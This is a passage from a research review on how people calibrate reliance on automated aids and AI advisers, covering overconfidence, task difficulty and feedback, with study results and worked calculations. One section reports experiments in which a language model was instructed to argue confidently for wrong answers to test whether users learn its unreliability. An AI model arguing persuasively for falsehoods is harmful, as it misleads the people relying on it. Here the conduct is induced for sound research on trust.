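These causes affect reliance differently. A slip in marking a scale changes the number the researcher records but not which source the person trusts. A person's score on an unlucky batch of questions is a poor guide to how they will do next time. But a person who has only a rough idea of how hard the task is may choose the wrong source, whether or not psychologists would call the error a bias.

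Juslin and colleagues also suspected that quiz writers favour surprising facts, which mislead people whose knowledge is usually reliable. They compared 35 "representative" sets of questions, which researchers had drawn at random from a defined group such as all the world's countries, with 95 "selected" sets, which researchers had chosen in some other or unstated way. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 72% on the representative sets and 64% on the selected ones. Overconfidence was therefore one point on the representative sets and nine points on the selected ones. Difficulty did not explain the whole difference. Among sets on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was five points with representative questions and ten with selected ones.

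The hard–easy effect also appeared in the representative sets. In 17 of these sets, from the researchers' own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for each ten-point fall in accuracy. After corrections for the ends of the scale and for the fact that accuracy is also used to calculate overconfidence, the rise was only 2.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

The corrections would change the outcome of the example. The straight lines that the researchers fitted to their data give these predictions for a person who is right 60% of the time:

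| Questions | Predicted overconfidence | Believed accuracy | Choice with a 72%-accurate aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 13 points | 73% | Themselves |
| Representative | 7 points | 67% | The aid |
| Representative, after both corrections | 1 point | 61% | The aid |

The last row is the least certain, because each correction rests on assumptions and the researchers warn that errors may accumulate when they apply both. The figures are averages, so some people would reject the aid in every row. Still, believing that accuracy is 75% when it is actually 60% seems more typical of quiz questions than of cases drawn at random.

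Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the hard-easy effect should appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. Finding it therefore reveals little about how people think. People can still be overconfident on hard tasks, as participants in Sieck and Arkes's juror experiments were, even though their cases were real survey respondents rather than trivia questions. General-knowledge questions can't show how overconfident people will be on every task they might use an aid for.

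### Overestimating a score but ranking oneself low

Even when people really are overconfident about a hard task, we cannot infer from that how they compare themselves with an aid. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for more accurate estimates.

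| Quiz | Mean score | Mean estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Overplacement is the margin by which people thought they had beaten the other participant, minus the actual margin. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought the other participant had scored even higher.

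Moore and Healy explain both errors by a lack of information. Before a quiz, participants expected to get about five questions right. Taking it gave them a good but imperfect impression of their own score and a poorer one of anybody else's. The less they knew, the more their estimates leaned on what they had expected beforehand:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression from the quiz

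Suppose someone expected to score 5 on a quiz, then found it so hard that they think they got 1. If they give the prior expectation a weight of 0.1 for themselves and 0.4 for a stranger, they will estimate 1.4 for themselves and 2.6 for the stranger. If both scored 1, this person has overestimated their own score and still wrongly ranked themselves below the stranger.

The results fit this account, but the hard quizzes were so hard that people had little room to underestimate scores. Nobody can estimate a score below zero, so careless or uncertain estimates of a score near zero will mostly be too high. This could have raised people's estimates of the other participant's score more than estimates of their own, because they knew less about the other participant.

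The finding's implications for reliance depend on what the user knows about the aid. A person who knows that the aid is right 72% of the time doesn't have to guess its accuracy from their own experience. They may overestimate only themselves, and a harder task should then make them neglect the aid more. A person who knows nothing about the aid is much like a participant guessing a stranger's score. They will judge the aid by what they expect of machines, which for the Fort Sill students was about 93% accuracy. A hard task would then lower their opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the aid, and they would follow the aid more readily, even if it were poor.

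### Harder tasks often lead people to use aids more

In the research reviewed by Patton (2023) in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, people usually relied on automated aids more as their tasks became more demanding, although a few studies found the opposite. In an experiment by Schwark and co-workers, people agreed with an automated system more when the researchers told them that a trial would be difficult, whether or not it was.

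Those studies mostly used aids that were always present. Patton ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to switch an aid on. In the first, they managed a simulated warehouse and did a second task, either easy or hard, that the automation did not help with. People performed worse in the hard version and found it more demanding, but they were no less confident in themselves and did not use the automation more.

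The other two experiments made the aided task itself harder. Participants steered a ship on a screen and had to work out which of the other ships was hunting or shadowing them. The aid highlighted suspicious ships. After practising with and without it, participants could choose on each trial whether to use it. In the second experiment, 50 people switched it on for 52% of trials with five other ships and 63% of trials with 20. This is weak evidence that people use the aid more when the task is harder, because a test across all four levels of difficulty found no significant difference.

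The third experiment, with 86 people, produced a clearer result:

| Other ships | Right answers | Confidence in oneself | Trust in the aid | Trials with the aid switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 2.4 | 3.3 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 83% |

The accuracy figures combine trials with and without the aid, and confidence and trust are average ratings. People seem to have noticed that they were doing worse, lost confidence in themselves and used the aid more. Their trust in the aid barely changed, so lower self-confidence is the more likely reason. In the warehouse experiment, confidence did not fall and use of the aid did not rise.

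In a statistical model that included both the number of ships and self-confidence, each separately predicted use of the aid, so some people may have switched it on simply because the screen was crowded. Self-confidence was only loosely related to how well participants did without help (a correlation of 0.34).

Using an aid more does not always mean relying on it better. A person can switch an aid on and still ignore what it highlights, and Patton's measure does not show how often people followed wrong suggestions. The aid in the second experiment also became less reliable as the task got harder and people needed more help. By the end of a trial, it highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time when there were five ships, but only 62% of the time when there were 20.

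### Falling further short of the best possible result

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) compares people's performance with the best they could have achieved. Its 127 participants did a signal detection task both with and without an aid. The task's difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between participants. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible level. It fell furthest short when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable, and the loss of accuracy was substantial.

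A harder task does not by itself produce such a shortfall. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* bases the benchmark on a person's sensitivity without the aid, so the benchmark is lower for someone who finds the task hard. The researchers conclude that people do not increase their dependence on an aid enough when the aid is better or their own task is harder.

This finding is compatible with the evidence that people use aids more on harder tasks, because the ideal amount of dependence also rises. For example, suppose an aid is right 93% of the time and a person's d′ falls from 2 to 1, lowering their unaided accuracy from 84% to 69%. The ideal shift in the person's threshold after each verdict from the aid then doubles from 1.29 to 2.59. If the person shifts it by 0.6 on the easy task and 1.0 on the hard one, they depend on the aid more on the hard task, but the gap between their accuracy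 and the ideal grows from about two percentage points to four.

Someone who did not adjust at all would lose more. These figures are for a person who always shifts their threshold by 0.6, about the average in the coloured-dot experiments of Bartlett and McCarley:

| Person alone | Aid alone | Best possible together | With a fixed shift of 0.6 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 75% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0.0 points |
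| 69% | 75% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 1.4 points |
| 84% | 93% | 94.7% | 92.5% | 2.2 points |
| 69% | 93% | 93.0% | 83.6% | 9.4 points |

The shortfall is largest with the harder task and the better aid, as in the experiment, even though the person does the same thing in every row. A growing shortfall therefore doesn't show that uncertainty changed how people think. They may have used the same poor rule throughout and lost more by it when the task was harder.

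That rule may be the mixture of threshold shifts and random deference that best fitted people's answers in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*. The researchers made the task harder for some groups by spreading the numerical readings more widely. Deferring at random also loses people more accuracy on a hard task if they do it no more often than on an easy one. Someone who defers to a 93%-accurate aid on a random half of trials, and ignores it on the rest, will be right about 88% of the time if their own accuracy is 84%, but only 81% if it is 69%.

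The benchmark uses hit rates and false-alarm rates, and the models of strategy describe people's answers, so neither paper's main result depends on participants' confidence. These results therefore do not prove that overconfidence caused the larger loss on hard tasks. A person would keep their old thresholds if they did not notice that their accuracy had dropped, or if they noticed but did not know what to do about it.

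Some calculations suggest that overconfidence alone would not cause a large loss when people can weigh the evidence case by case. Suppose the person whose accuracy fell from 84% to 69% still believes it is 84%, but otherwise combines the evidence perfectly. With the 93%-accurate aid, they will be right about 91% of the time, two points below the best possible result. A larger loss suggests that people are using a poor rule for combining the evidence, or that they also have a false belief about the aid. Overconfidence can do more damage when people must choose one source for every case, as the 12-point loss in the earlier example shows.

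The effect of the aid's reliability also counts against overconfidence as the only cause. Even people who greatly overrate themselves should shift their thresholds more than twice as far for an aid that is right 93% of the time as for one that is right 75% of the time. If they don't, they have either failed to recognize how reliable the aid is or failed to act on it.

To separate these causes, a researcher could ask participants at each level of difficulty how often they expect to be right without the aid, before they see any of its verdicts. If overconfidence causes the extra loss, people whose estimates drop as much as their accuracy does should lose little more on the hard task than on the easy one. Patton's ratings of self-confidence are closer to this measure than anything in the signal detection studies, but a researcher can't tell from a rating on a short scale whether someone who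 is right 60% of the time thinks they are right 60% or 75% of the time.

### Difficult tasks and unpredictable ones

A task can be hard because a person cannot make full use of the evidence, or because the evidence doesn't determine the answer. Strictly, only the second is task uncertainty. On a screen with 28 moving ships, the movements may reveal which ship is hostile, and a better machine could follow them all even though a person can't. But when readings from signals and non-signals overlap widely, even a skilled, attentive person who has only the reading can't avoid errors.

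Experiments can hide this difference. In the coloured-dot task, the aid did not analyse the images, so it would have stayed 93% accurate however hard they were. An aid that must work from the same evidence as its user is usually less accurate when that evidence is weaker. Sieck and Arkes's equation was right about three-quarters of the time because five facts about a juror are not enough to predict the juror's opinions reliably.

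If a task becomes harder only for the person, the gap in accuracy between person and aid widens, and ignoring the aid lowers accuracy more. The gap tends to shrink when the outcome itself becomes less predictable. The person in the first example might fall from 60% to 55% correct while the aid falls from 72% to 58%, so rejecting the aid would lower accuracy by three percentage points instead of 12. If the answers were pure chance, both would be right half the time, and whether the person followed the aid would make no difference.

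People may reject aids more often when outcomes are unpredictable, even though each rejection does less harm. Even a good aid makes many mistakes on such a task, and users who expect near-perfection may blame it for errors that no method could have avoided. Some may also prefer their own judgement because it seems more likely to give an exact answer, a preference that Dietvorst and Bharti studied in uncertain domains.

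## Whether feedback corrects the beliefs and changes reliance

When people rely badly on an aid because they misjudge error rates, accurate information can help only if they revise their estimates and then act on the new ones, and either step can fail. Participants in Sieck and Arkes's first experiment stayed overconfident after learning the right answer for 120 jurors. Among the Fort Sill students who knew that the detector had made far fewer errors than they had, most still chose their own answers.

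Researchers have mostly given people four kinds of information:

| Information | What a person can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each case | Whether they and the aid were right that time | Both error rates, which they must work out |
| Feedback on their own calibration | How their confidence compares with their accuracy | How accurate the aid is |
| The aid's overall accuracy | How often the aid is right on average | Which of its answers are wrong |
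| A confidence value for each answer | How sure the aid is about this case | Whether the value is a good guide |

### How far beliefs move after each outcome

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured both people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy and their reliance on it. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with ten trials of each task. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated the AI's future accuracy. The researchers compared these estimates with those Bayes' rule would give.

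By that rule, someone who starts at 70% and gives this estimate the weight of ten observed cases should move up to 73% after one success, or down to 64% after one failure. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have. The second step, from belief to reliance, worked better. Participants used the AI's answers more often when they thought it was more accurate, and this belief affected their reliance more than their confidence in themselves did.

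In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. This does not prove that people update well when they do update, because leaving out the estimates that did not move is bound to raise the average. Some people may also have changed their minds too slightly to bother moving a slider. But small changes should have added up over ten trials, and for some people they did not. Participants who never changed an estimate ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, as far as they had been at the start. The others narrowed the gap from 31 points to 21.

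Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. An estimate that was ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate three or four points higher in the next. The researchers argue that a rational user would form a new estimate for each task, since the system's accuracy differed between tasks. But some carry-over seems sensible, because a system that is good at one task may well be good at another.

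### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people learn how reliable a conversational AI is. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered each again.

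The adviser was usually a language model with instructions to argue for an answer that the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the language model's answer in that last conversation:

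| Experiment | Last question | Right answers shown? | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant was sure about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
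| 4 | One the participant was sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, suggested that people can learn how reliable an adviser is only if they see the right answers. Because those experiments took place at different times, the researchers assigned feedback at random in the third, which had 420 students. The result was the same. Participants who saw the right answers followed the helpful model much more often than the unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Participants who didn't see them followed the unhelpful model more often than the helpful one (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

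The percentages vary so much between experiments mainly because the last question differed. In the first two experiments, participants were unsure of their original answer to that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third, participants were 95% confident on average, and the estimate was about 3%. The switching rate was therefore about 20 points above chance in the first experiment (61%) and about 18 points above chance in the third (21%), though the difference from chance in the third was not statistically significant.

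In the third experiment, the model was always wrong on the last question, even if it had been right on all the others. Everyone who followed it gave up a correct answer, and feedback made people more likely to do this if the model had a good record (67% against 38%). Following the model may still have been sensible. Feedback had shown these participants the model's successes, and also that they were wrong on two of the four earlier questions despite feeling sure about all four. This gave them reason both to trust the model more and to trust themselves less, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The gap between the helpful and unhelpful models is easier to interpret, because both groups learned the same thing about their own answers.

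### Rated unreliable but still followed

At the end of the first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life. The unhelpful model averaged 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one. Participants also knew the unhelpful model was often wrong, rating how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7, yet 61% had just adopted its answer.

These figures do not directly contradict each other. The rating is an average on a scale with no fixed meaning, and participants gave it after seeing whether the model's last answer was right. A person can distrust an adviser in general and still prefer its answer to a guess. Suppose a participant first expected the model to be right 90% of the time and gave that expectation the weight of ten observed cases. After four failures, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate only to 64% (9/14), which is still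 better than a coin toss.

The model's arguments probably mattered too. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint with the model's answer, while others had a conversation with it. Among participants who had seen the right answers to earlier questions, an always-wrong model persuaded 6% of those who got the hint and 21% of those who had the conversation. Without that feedback, it persuaded 16% and 48%. People may know that a source is bad and still find a particular argument convincing. Judging an argument on its merits makes sense if one can spot its flaws, but participants in the first experiment could not spot them on the last question, where the model persuaded 82% of them when it was wrong and 76% when it was right.

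Participants did better on questions they felt sure about. In the third experiment's early conversations, when participants received no feedback, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But participants who resisted its false claims did not become more suspicious of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. In the second experiment, participants' beliefs did become slightly more accurate. They rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both equally.

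People did not learn from feedback why the model was wrong. Participants in the first experiment thought it about as likely that the unhelpful model had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

### Why people learn so little without the right answers

People who get no feedback tend to judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. An experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied advisers' accuracy and their rate of agreement separately. Without feedback, participants reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, but accuracy made no difference to the trust they reported. Agreement also affected trust among participants who did get feedback.

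Agreement is a good sign only if one's own answers are good. On two-choice questions, a person with accuracy M and an adviser with accuracy A, who err independently, will agree this often:

M × A + (1 − M) × (1 − A)

The less people know about a subject, the less they can learn about an aid by comparing its answers with their own. Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate aid on 74% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 56%. Someone who is right half the time will agree with each aid on 50% of questions, and so can't use agreement to judge which is more accurate. Jones and colleagues' participants were in this position, since they got about half the questions right. The researchers had also fixed the rate of agreement in the first four conversations.

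### Trust that starts high

The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. All 263 decision-makers saw the right answers. Across all conversations, they ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the model much more than it helped people. In the last conversation, human advisers who had always been right persuaded 51% of participants, compared with 45% for those who had been right half the time. Human advisers often gave poor reasons for correct answers, which may be why a good record did so little to increase trust in them.

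In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, so a good record could add little to its influence. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Bias toward automation predicts this pattern, which means that feedback matters most when it reveals errors.

These experiments probably make people look worse at judging AI than they usually are. Participants had only five short conversations and were not paid for being right. The researchers also chose hard questions. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, and even answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. On ordinary questions, people would know enough to catch more of an adviser's errors. The model also argued for falsehoods on purpose and showed no doubt, whereas an assistant that errs by accident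 may show signs that it is wrong.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

People can learn much more from feedback when they have more trials and a simpler task. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch coloured dots for one second and then see an AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned at once whether they had judged correctly. The two colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence values were the only useful evidence. The AI was right half the time, but what its confidence meant depended on the participant's group:

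| AI's confidence | When its answer was probably right | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI about as well as they learned to use a standard one. Reversed confidence was harder to learn, and 44% of participants in that group were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

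Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence into the person's belief that it is right. Both appear as log odds, which for a probability p means ln(p/(1 − p)):

log odds of belief = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to differences in its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. According to the fitted model, the average participant began by treating a stated confidence of 60% as a 71% chance that the AI was right. By the end, participants with the overconfident AI treated it as a chance of about 32%. The true figure was about 1%, so their estimate was still much too high, but it was below 50%, which was enough for a correct yes-or-no judgement.

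This experiment shows that beliefs about an aid can improve quickly. It is weaker evidence about reliance, because participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's output. The confidence values were also unusually informative. Someone who used them perfectly would have been right on 97% of trials.

### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the other belief, people's confidence in their own judgement. Participants read short profiles of people and judged whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. In one study, 241 participants worked without AI. Some had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong, some could bet on their answers, and some first had a feedback session. In that session they judged 20 profiles, saw the right answer to each, learned whether they had been too confident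 or not confident enough, and saw a graph of their confidence and accuracy.

Thinking of reasons and the feedback session both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. Participants with no such help were the worst calibrated, yet they were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than the two groups that improved.

In the next study, 117 people judged profiles with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half had the feedback session first. This group was better calibrated than the others, and more accurate both before and after seeing the AI's advice. They also scored lower on under-reliance, but not on over-reliance.

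Under-reliance may have fallen because people made fewer mistakes of their own, rather than because they used advice better. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI had been right, so their measure falls when people's first answers improve, even if they treat advice exactly as before. Suppose the AI is right on 100 cases and people switch to its answer in 27% of disagreements, the rate Ma and colleagues report. Someone who first gets 70 cases right will end up with about 22 wrong answers, and someone who first gets 78 right will end up with about 16. The feedback session included 20 practice cases with answers, so it probably taught people about incomes as well as about their confidence.

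The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they were right after disagreeing with the AI, which is a fairer measure. With feedback, however, people more often settled disagreements by following whichever side was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but increased them when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Correcting one belief can therefore lead to more errors if the other source of evidence is misleading.

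People's confidence in themselves can also move towards the confidence an AI states, as in the experiment that Koch describes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), who ran that experiment, report in *As Confidence Aligns* that the effect was weaker when participants saw whether each decision was right. A confidence display may therefore help people judge the aid but make them worse at judging themselves, unless they also see whether each decision was right.

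### Confidence labels that people used without benefit

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also labeled its recommendations "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60% accuracy. After every mission, all the students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

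Students used the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. But they did no better overall than students without the labels. In signal detection terms, the labels moved students' threshold for accepting advice but did not improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

The labels may simply have had little to offer. Even at 60%, the aid was right more often than not, so a student with no other evidence should have accepted its advice every time. The labels could help only students who had evidence of their own and needed to know how much weight to give it. Applying the formulas for an ideal user, and assuming that the two labels were equally common and that errors were independent, gives these results:

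| Student's accuracy alone | Best possible without labels | Best possible with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| 84% | 87.3% | 88.8% |

An experiment with about 65 people in each group could easily miss gains of this size, especially if people realised only part of them.

Confidence values are more useful when they change which answer is more likely to be right. The paper describes an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for handling ice on an aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which was a good policy with this aid, although it meant rejecting some correct advice.

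Students did make better decisions when they could see how the vehicle aid had reached its recommendation. In half of the missions, a more detailed display showed which factors the aid had considered and how it had scored each vehicle. With this display, students accepted more of the aid's correct advice and decided faster, but they did not reject more of its wrong advice. The display let them check the aid's work on each mission, which they could not have done with a statement about its average accuracy.

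Explanations do not always work so well. In two experiments reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), showing people the outcomes increased the weight they gave to an AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations, while explanations had a smaller and less dependable effect. Giving advice more weight is an improvement only if people gave it too little before. Explanations can also increase that weight without helping people tell right advice from wrong, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

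### What correction requires

Feedback seems to work best when people learn the correct answer soon after each decision. Four failures by the always-wrong adviser were enough to change people's behaviour, but that was an extreme case. Most aids are only somewhat better or worse than their users, so it takes many cases to tell whether the aid or the user is better.

Only cases in which a person and an aid disagree provide evidence of which is more accurate. When they give the same answer, the outcome shows only whether both were right. Suppose a person is right on 70% of two-choice cases and an aid on 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38% of cases, and the aid will be right in 63% of those disagreements. In ten cases, they will disagree about four times, and the chance that the aid is right in at least three of the four is only 53%. In 50 cases, they will disagree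 about 19 times, and the chance that the aid is right in most of them is 88%. Even someone who kept a perfect tally could therefore reach the wrong conclusion after a few weeks of occasional use.

People rarely keep such a tally, and showing them one may not be enough. Sieck and Arkes's graphs increased participants' use of the equation only when participants also had to answer questions about the graphs from memory. None of these experiments tested feedback on disagreements separately from other feedback, so the case for it is based more on arithmetic than on evidence about behaviour.

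Many real tasks do not provide this kind of feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask conversational AI about things they don't already know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. A failed job application could be due to the advice, the applicant or the competition. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

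Acting on advice can also hide the outcome that would have tested it. A bank that rejects a loan application because of an aid's warning never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If it approves only the loans that the aid favours, its staff could learn how often the aid's approvals are wrong, but not how often its rejections are.

When outcomes are slow to appear or hidden, people can practise on past cases with known answers, as in Ma and colleagues' feedback session. The past cases must resemble the new ones, including in how often targets occur.
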